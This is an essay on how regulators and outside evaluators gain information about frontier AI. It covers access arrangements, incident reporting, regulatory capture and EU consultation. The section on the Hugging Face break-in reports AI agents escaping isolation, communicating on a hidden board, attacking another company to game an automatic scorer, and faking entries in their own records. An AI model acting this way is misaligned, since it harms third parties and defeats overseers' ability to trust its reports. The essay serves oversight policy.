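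Developers build some powerful models for their own research and never sell them. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also shared the models' raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers, which can reveal whether an agent cheated to pass a test.

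After an incident, investigators need to know which models took part, which safeguards were on and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They then have to trace the behaviour to the training that encouraged it and judge whether the developer's fix would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

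### Four ways to get access

| Arrangement | What it covers | What a company can refuse | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements | Leading models, before and after release | Any request | AISI's help and goodwill |
| US voluntary framework (executive order of June 2026) | Models with advanced hacking abilities, for up to 30 days | Formally, everything | No legal penalty, but officials have other tools |
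| EU AI Office's powers (since 2 August 2026) | Documents, source code and models that the AI Act covers | Nothing the Act entitles the office to, although the company can go to court | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Evaluators inside companies (Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026) | Daily work, with access like an employee's | Not settled; Anthropic's current version excludes three kinds of information | Would depend on the law |

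#### Agreements in Britain and the United States

AISI's agreements have worked better than their lack of legal force would suggest. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, the first joint test of this kind. They reported that people could trick the model into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Developers have good reasons to take part, since they get expert testing and can mention it to customers. But if a developer hands over a model only a week before launch, AISI can do little to get more time.

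The American executive order of 2 June told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Because 30 days is a maximum, access could last only two days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

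The order rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer that refuses therefore breaks no rule. But less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, so other developers may doubt that refusing is safe. Officials can then influence companies without telling them what they have to do.

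#### Legal powers in the EU

The AI Office also relied on agreement at first. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic would give it access to the Mythos model, launched in April. Since August the office has been able to demand such access. The Commission says developers must also notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials should therefore hear about a model well before its release.

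A company can still answer a formal question narrowly or dispute whether the AI Act covers a particular model. The office will probably get most of its information through informal dialogues, where a company can decline to answer and wait to see whether a formal demand follows. The legal powers are useful even if the office rarely uses them, because companies know it can make a formal demand.

#### Evaluators inside the company

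In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and would report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he included such evaluators in an outline for a law, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The outline would also require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

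Anthropic already voluntarily gives METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

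On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations limited access. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

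Some of these limits are reasonable, because an evaluator who works at two developers could carry secrets from one to the other. But information about how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

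Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits their access, but a bank does not choose its examiners, and they work for an agency that can punish it. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

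A law based on Amodei's idea should let the regulator choose the evaluators, as it should for licensed verifiers. It should also give the regulator a right to the unredacted report, even if the public gets a shorter one. Companies could then protect their secrets from competitors without hiding them from the government.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is a useful test of these arrangements because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both fairly open about it. It began while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate, and hundreds eventually attacked Hugging Face.

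| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 13–15 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems |
| 16 July | The public | The same, but not whose AI system it was |
| 21 July | The public | The agents ran on OpenAI's models |
| 27–30 July | The public | A detailed timeline from Hugging Face, followed by corrections |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research | The first transcripts, at OpenAI's offices |
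| 26 August | The public | How the agents organised themselves and why they attacked |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account of the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still checking whether customer data was affected. Hugging Face also notified law enforcement, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, according to Fortune (2026).

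#### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate an attack by AI agents, and they spent six days at its offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, whereas news reports had described a single rogue agent.

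The report also better explained the agents' motive. Some ExploitGym tasks were flawed and could not be solved as intended, and many agents were given these tasks. These agents looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They could already work out the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found them. Some therefore researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own logs, because the explanation was in the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

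OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually reviewed. They got the rest after pointing out gaps. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30.

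Two other limits would affect any regulator doing the same work. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it was often biased towards the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They also acknowledged that they feared discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on companies' invitations.

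#### What each government could demand

Britain could ask OpenAI for information but had no AI law under which to demand it. The American voluntary framework was not due until August. It would not have helped much, because it concerns access before release, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. California concluded that the break-in fell short of its reporting threshold. Criminal investigators could presumably have sought records through a court, but their job is to prove a crime, not to find out whether the next model would carry out a similar attack.

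The EU had the strongest powers, but they took effect on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended. From then on, the AI Office could have demanded the transcripts and training records that METR never examined. OpenAI might have objected that the AI Act mainly concerns models on the EU market. That argument would have been stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public release. Lawmakers should settle this question, most simply by giving the regulator the right to investigate any model that causes harm outside its developer's systems, whether or not the model is for sale.

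### Incident reports that companies will actually file

There were warning signs before the break-in. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Reporting the boards would have been useful even if they had caused no damage, because testers at other companies could have looked for the same behaviour. A law that requires companies to report only serious harm misses this kind of information, and a company has little reason to volunteer it to an agency that can fine it.

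American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the crew that crashed never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the scheme to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots.

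Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports about mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts can call the person for details, then remove the names and add the case to a public database. They also warn the FAA and the industry about urgent dangers. The FAA pays for the scheme but does not use the reports to punish people, and somebody who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

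AI regulation could have two similar channels. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the regulator, by deadlines like those in the EU's code of practice. In June, Anthropic proposed a 15-day deadline for serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That seems long for an attack that lasted less than a week. Reports of near misses would go to a neutral body that could not fine anyone. Britain's AISI would suit this job, but the EU's AI Office would not, because its investigations can lead to fines.

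NASA's scheme also suggests a better rule than the American draft law's ban on regulating with information that companies have shared. The FAA agrees not to punish the person who reported a mistake, but it can still write a rule against the danger. An AI law should likewise limit punishment for what companies report while letting the regulator use the information to write rules.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a few companies run tests with tens of thousands of agents, so readers might guess the source of an anonymous report. The neutral body could publish patterns from several companies instead of single cases. It could also accept reports from individual employees, who may see a problem before their managers decide how to classify it. These employees would need protection from dismissal and from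 confidentiality agreements. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs of large majorities in the new US Congress for protecting whistleblowers and for compulsory incident reports to Congress.

Early incident reports will contain errors, and the rules should allow for them. Hugging Face's first notice left open what the company did not yet know. Its later reconstruction wrongly linked another organisation's infrastructure to the attack, and the company corrected this on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A regulator should ask for a short first report within days and a full one later. It should not penalise honest corrections, because otherwise lawyers will delay the first report until they are sure of every sentence.

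### Capture through information

A regulator can be captured without bribes or job offers if it learns about AI only from the companies it regulates. Developers decide which tests to run, what to call the results and which events count as incidents. Officials who read developers' reports every day start to use the same categories. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described a "security incident during model evaluation", while METR's report described hundreds of agents attacking another company. Both descriptions are accurate, but an official who had seen only the first might have filed the case as a testing problem.

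Banking offers some evidence that capture can happen quickly. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed so many problems before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim that they were too deferential to the banks, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Many of these supervisors worked inside the banks, as Amodei's evaluators would inside AI companies.

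#### How the channels compare

Secondments from companies carry a high risk, because secondees bring the developer's idea of what is normal along with their knowledge. If AI agents at a secondee's company often escaped their test environments, the secondee might describe an escape as routine, and colleagues at the regulator would have little experience of their own with which to judge that claim. Conflict-of-interest rules do not solve this problem, because the secondee may honestly believe the escape is routine.

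Technical dialogues are probably even riskier. A few officials meet the same few companies for months, with nobody in the room who has a reason to disagree. Officials also need the companies' cooperation for the next meeting, much as METR needed OpenAI's. A regulator still needs these dialogues, because officials learn things in them that no document contains.

Public consultations are safer because anybody can respond and outsiders can read the responses, but they produce the shallowest information because companies are unlikely to describe embarrassing failures in public. Large developers can answer every question at length, so officials who judge opinion by counting pages will give those companies' views too much weight.

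Sandboxes let officials meet smaller firms they might not otherwise encounter. But officials who have spent a year helping a product comply may want it to succeed. They also hear more about how the rules burden the company than about how the product affects the people it is used on, unless those people take part in the trial.

The channels through which a regulator learns most are therefore also the most likely to change how its officials think. Avoiding them would leave officials ignorant, so it is better to keep them and add information from people with other interests.

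#### Safeguards

A contact log is the cheapest safeguard. Officials would record the date, length, participants and general subject of every contact with a company, and the regulator would publish the log every three months, leaving out details of open cases. If three developers accounted for 80% of the hours, managers could see whose view of AI their officials were mostly hearing. Officials might respond by moving awkward conversations to private phones, so the rule needs to cover informal contacts, and someone has to check compliance occasionally.

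For every major finding, the regulator should have at least one piece of evidence that the developer did not supply. This can come from the regulator's own tests, outside scientists, or another company involved in an incident. In July, Hugging Face's logs let outsiders check part of OpenAI's account, and OpenAI's transcripts explained what Hugging Face had seen, but neither source would have been enough alone. The regulator could also give one member of each case team the job of arguing against the developer's explanation, and move staff to a different developer every two or three years.

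Small firms need the same access to the regulator as large ones, both for fairness and because they notice different things. If an official privately tells one developer how to read a rule, the regulator should publish the answer without the company's name so that others can rely on it. It could also reserve a fixed share of its meeting hours for small firms and offer to meet online, so that a start-up does not need an office in Brussels or Washington.

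Businesses that use AI in their own work are an even more neglected source of information. A hospital may notice that an update has made a tool less reliable weeks before the developer does, and it has no product launch to protect. It should be able to report this directly to the regulator. The regulator should also pass information to these businesses. If a developer reports a fault in a model that several banks use, the regulator should warn the banks itself, not let the developer decide whether to tell them.

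A regulator would also benefit from recording who first told it about each serious incident. If developers were first every time for two years, the regulator probably has no other way of hearing about problems and is missing incidents that developers prefer not to report, though the developers might instead be unusually candid.

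## Giving researchers and the public a part

Some problems with AI systems come to light only because outsiders look for them. In 2023 two newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports and Wired, obtained the model that the city of Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. They found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch. A regulator that relied on the city or its supplier for information would probably not have learned this.

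Outsiders can also check a developer's explanation independently, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in. They can help decide what a regulator should work on first. A scientist can estimate how much a model would help a hacker, but that estimate does not settle whether the regulator should assign more staff to hacking than to unfair loan decisions. A regulator can defend such choices more easily if the people who live with the risks had a say in them. Checking and setting priorities need different people, because a random sample of the public could not check a test for biological weapons and computer scientists have no mandate to speak for the public.

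### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the best-documented attempt to involve outsiders in writing AI safety rules. The AI Office first planned to draft it in private but changed course after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. They divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies govern risk.

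The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who ran the groups and wrote the text. The AI Act gives developers the leading role in drafting and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, so the office could have let companies write most of the Code. But the chairs had little bargaining power, because signing is voluntary and a strict code that companies refused to sign would have achieved little.

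After each draft, participants could answer polls, send written comments or submit questions online. They could also apply to speak, but each meeting had only ten speaking slots, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

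| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Starting point for comments |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Separated risks that developers must assess from "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list; softened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts" |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | 40 measures; four risks that every developer of the most advanced models must assess |

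#### What each side complained about

Google correctly told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, but access mattered more than numbers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the AI Act.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while some 350 other organisations did not. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and they relied partly on anonymous interviews. The Commission had promised to share the workshop minutes with everyone, but participants said they never received them. In the larger meetings, people without a speaking slot could not unmute themselves or type comments, only react with emojis. A representative of the European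 Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names as they appeared on her screen.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Officials then told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19. The developers seem to have kept their access almost to the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as it finished the text.

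Some separate meetings with developers were reasonable, because the chairs needed to know whether a proposed test was technically possible and companies are unlikely to discuss their weaknesses in front of rivals and a thousand other people. Publishing the minutes and holding equivalent workshops for other groups from the start would have taken little effort and addressed most of the complaint.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission also hired consultants to support the drafting, and that campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants' conflicts of interest. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict. But insiders said the consultants reviewed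 or summarised written comments for the chairs, and someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence which arguments the chairs notice.

#### The argument over discrimination

In papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, and the third draft of the Code made it one. This suggests but doesn't prove that lobbying worked, because the chairs had their own reasons. They wanted the Code to build on safety frameworks that companies already used. They also thought that such harms arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models, and that a systemic risk has to come from a model's most advanced capabilities, which discrimination doesn't require.

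*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from organisations including 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), rejected all of this. The organisations replied that most companies' frameworks had never seriously covered human rights, so copying them proved nothing. They argued that developers must assess systemic risks even if the companies that build products on their models also have duties. They added that the AI Act covers models whose impact matches that of the most capable ones. Their strongest example was child sexual abuse material, which the third draft had also left as an optional concern.

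The campaigners did not get what they wanted. In the final Code, the four compulsory risks are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they make the first judgement about whether such a risk exists. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), reports that civil society groups acknowledged improvements over the third draft but remained dissatisfied.

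#### Who signed

By March 2026, 24 developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the important companies have signed, which is a success for a voluntary document, but it may also mean that the Code requires little they were unwilling to do. According to the AI, Data & Analytics Network, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the Code "aligned with their needs" when she invited all developers to sign.

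The Code was hard to correct once it was written. A member of the European Parliament complained that it seems to sometimes excuse developers from keeping information on energy use that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. A law that relies on outside drafters should let the regulator send back individual measures.

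### The scientific panel

The Code's drafters finished their work and left, but the AI Act also creates two permanent groups of outsiders, a scientific panel and an advisory forum. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission chooses up to 60 experts for the panel through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. They may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their declarations of interest.

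Member states insisted on national quotas. Each country gets at least one expert if a qualified candidate applies, none gets more than three, and four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and wanted more people with experience of testing frontier models. The panel that the Commission appointed in June 2026 includes several such people, among them Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is also a member. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the EU and the three other countries, one below the limit of 12.

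People who know frontier models well tend to have ties to the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to place six people inside OpenAI. The independence rule covers an expert's own contracts more clearly than those of the expert's organisation, so the panel would need to keep such members off cases about companies their organisations work with. The panel's membership also raises a question about its independence from the AI Office. In November the Commission's list of members still included Alessandro Abate, whose appointment as the office's lead scientific adviser it had announced in August.

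#### What an alert can do

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Sending one takes a majority of all members, or 31 votes if the panel is full. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, order the developer to act, or close the alert. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

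Oddly, the rules do not require the office to explain why it closes an alert, even though it must give reasons when it refuses a much smaller request from the panel, for access to a developer's documents. The office can also stop the two-week clock by asking for more information. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

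So far the panel has mostly advised, and the European Commission has not mentioned any alert from it. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about recent cases of developers losing control of models. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every instance of a model breaking out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The experts probably made these questions harder to evade, since "every instance" covers escapes that caused no damage.

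### The advisory forum

The forum is supposed to represent industry, small companies, academia and civil society. The Commission picked 174 members from more than 700 applicants, and five European bodies, including the EU's fundamental rights agency, have permanent seats. Only 36 of the 174 represent registered non-profits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that wants more places for civil society. That number is only a rough measure of civil society's share, because some trade associations are also non-profits.

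A larger problem was that the forum did not meet until 19 June 2026, although applications had closed in September 2025. In the meantime the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI and worked on guidelines about them without the forum's advice. In a letter from ECNL (2026), more than 35 organisations and researchers complained to the head of the AI Office in April that they could not even find out when the office would announce the members.

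At its second meeting, in November, the forum adopted its rules of procedure, elected its two chairs and split into small groups to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. It has not yet published advice that could be compared with a later decision, and its size will make that harder. If every member spoke for two minutes, it would take almost six hours, so the detailed work will have to happen in small groups, which members with paid staff will find easier to attend.

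### Grants and open testing tools

A regulator can also pay outsiders to study questions that companies have little reason to investigate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a £5 million fund for research on subjects such as misuse and human oversight, offering up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund can support at least 25 projects and equals about a third of the yearly pay for 100 specialists at the institute's top salary. The researchers stay at their universities, so grants also avoid the pay and nationality rules that make hiring hard.

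Researchers who rely on a regulator's grants may avoid criticising it. The regulator can reduce this risk by letting outside reviewers choose the projects and by giving up any right to approve the results. Company money is a more serious problem. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. A safety institute can do this, but a regulator that might have to fine Anthropic should not run a research fund with it.

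AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use and modify since May 2024. A university group can run the same test on the same model as the institute, compare the results and find mistakes in the test. But developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. To prevent this, a regulator can publish the software and some sample tasks, and keep the questions for official tests secret.

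Researchers also need permission to study AI models. A developer's terms of use may let it close the account of anyone who tries to break a model's safeguards, even if they only want to report the weakness. The EU's law on online platforms lets researchers vetted by a national authority request data from the largest platforms, but the AI Act gives them no similar right. A regulator could ask for such a right, along with protection for researchers who test models in good faith and report their findings privately before making them public.

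### A public deliberation in Taiwan

Regulators can use deliberative polls to hear from the public, beyond experts and organised groups. In these polls, a random sample of people answer questions, discuss the subject with balanced information, and then answer the same questions again. Taiwan's digital ministry held one in March 2024 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, on how to deal with false information and how online platforms should use AI against it.

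The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 of the volunteers to match the population in characteristics such as age and region. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, with software managing the discussion, and put questions to experts. Large majorities favoured stronger duties for platforms, including checks on who pays for advertisements.

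In July 2024 Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove scam advertisements quickly. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time of the poll, has often described the law as a result of the poll. The poll probably helped, but fake celebrity endorsements had already made scam advertisements a national scandal, and the government might have acted anyway. The poll's clearest contribution was showing broad support, which made it harder for platforms to present the rules as an attack on free speech.

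The subject also suited a one-day event, because nearly everybody had seen a scam advertisement. It is much harder to decide how much risk of losing control of an AI system is worth taking for faster medical research. A regulator that wanted the public's view on that question would need several weekends, and should promise in advance to answer the recommendations in writing.

### Which harms should come first

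The AI Office's safety unit has 38 people, and outsiders disagree about how the office should use them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological weapons and loss of control just because neither has yet produced a visible "warning shot".

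Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT, now one of the forum's two chairs, gave nearly the opposite warning in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. She urged the Commission not to put all its supervisory resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, and not to base its priorities on headlines.

Touzet argues that the possible harm is large and that no other body is in place to prevent it, since national bodies can already investigate discrimination but do not test models for help with weapons. Lázaro Cabrera argues that present harms are more certain, because people are already suffering from unfair automated decisions and fake sexual images, while estimates of catastrophic risk depend on tests that are still unreliable. National bodies are also weaker than they appear, because many lack staff and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

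Touzet seems right that the scarcest staff should work on catastrophic risks. Someone who can test a model for loss of control is hard to replace, and there is no second chance to prevent a catastrophe. Everyday harms need less of that skill, because victims, journalists and charities can often find the evidence themselves, as they did in Rotterdam. The regulator then needs a few people to receive the evidence and the will to act on it. The AI Office could reserve perhaps five or six of its safety staff, and a fixed share of any research grants, for harms outside the four compulsory risks. It could then publish each year how it divided its time, so that both sides could argue from real figures.

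### Whether consultation is worth the trouble

The drafting of the Code supports the objection that consultation favours the well funded. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process, and a participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the largest companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Opening meetings to everyone does not remove that advantage, so the regulator should pay for participation. Funding one person half-time at each of 40 non-commercial organisations for nine months, at a full-time rate of €80,000 a year, would cost €1.2 million. Small businesses without lobbyists should also be able to apply. An independent body should choose the recipients, so that officials cannot reward friendly critics.

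The objection that consultation slows decisions is weaker. The chairs missed their legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks, but they still finished before developers' duties began in August. Part of the delay came after the third draft, when work paused because of criticism and the Commission consulted developers again. The EU's technical standards for high-risk AI come from a narrower process and have taken more than three years. In an emergency, a regulator should not hold a consultation before it stops a dangerous model, but it can ask for comments before the order becomes permanent.

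The complaint that consultation changes nothing is harder to dismiss. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the Code's drafting. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although one representative said their presence let officials "rubber stamp" the result. Participants cannot tell whether anybody considered their advice unless the regulator answers it. American agencies must respond to significant comments when they write regulations, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. This requirement makes rules slower to write, and large companies use it to sue, so an AI regulator should answer comments by subject instead of individually. The chairs of the Code could have explained in a page why they moved discrimination to the optional list. The AI Office should have to publish its reasons within a month whenever it closes an alert from the scientific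 panel.

Outsiders also need to see results, so the halt to publications by the US government's testing centre matters to researchers as well as politicians. In the EU, the Commission must publish the panel's opinions unless this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is too broad, because it could cover an opinion that is merely awkward during trade talks. A better law would let the regulator withhold only genuine trade secrets, instructions that would help an attacker and, for perhaps 90 days, security flaws the developer has not yet fixed. The regulator would also have to list every document it held back, with the date and the exception it used, so that a journalist or a court could challenge the decision.
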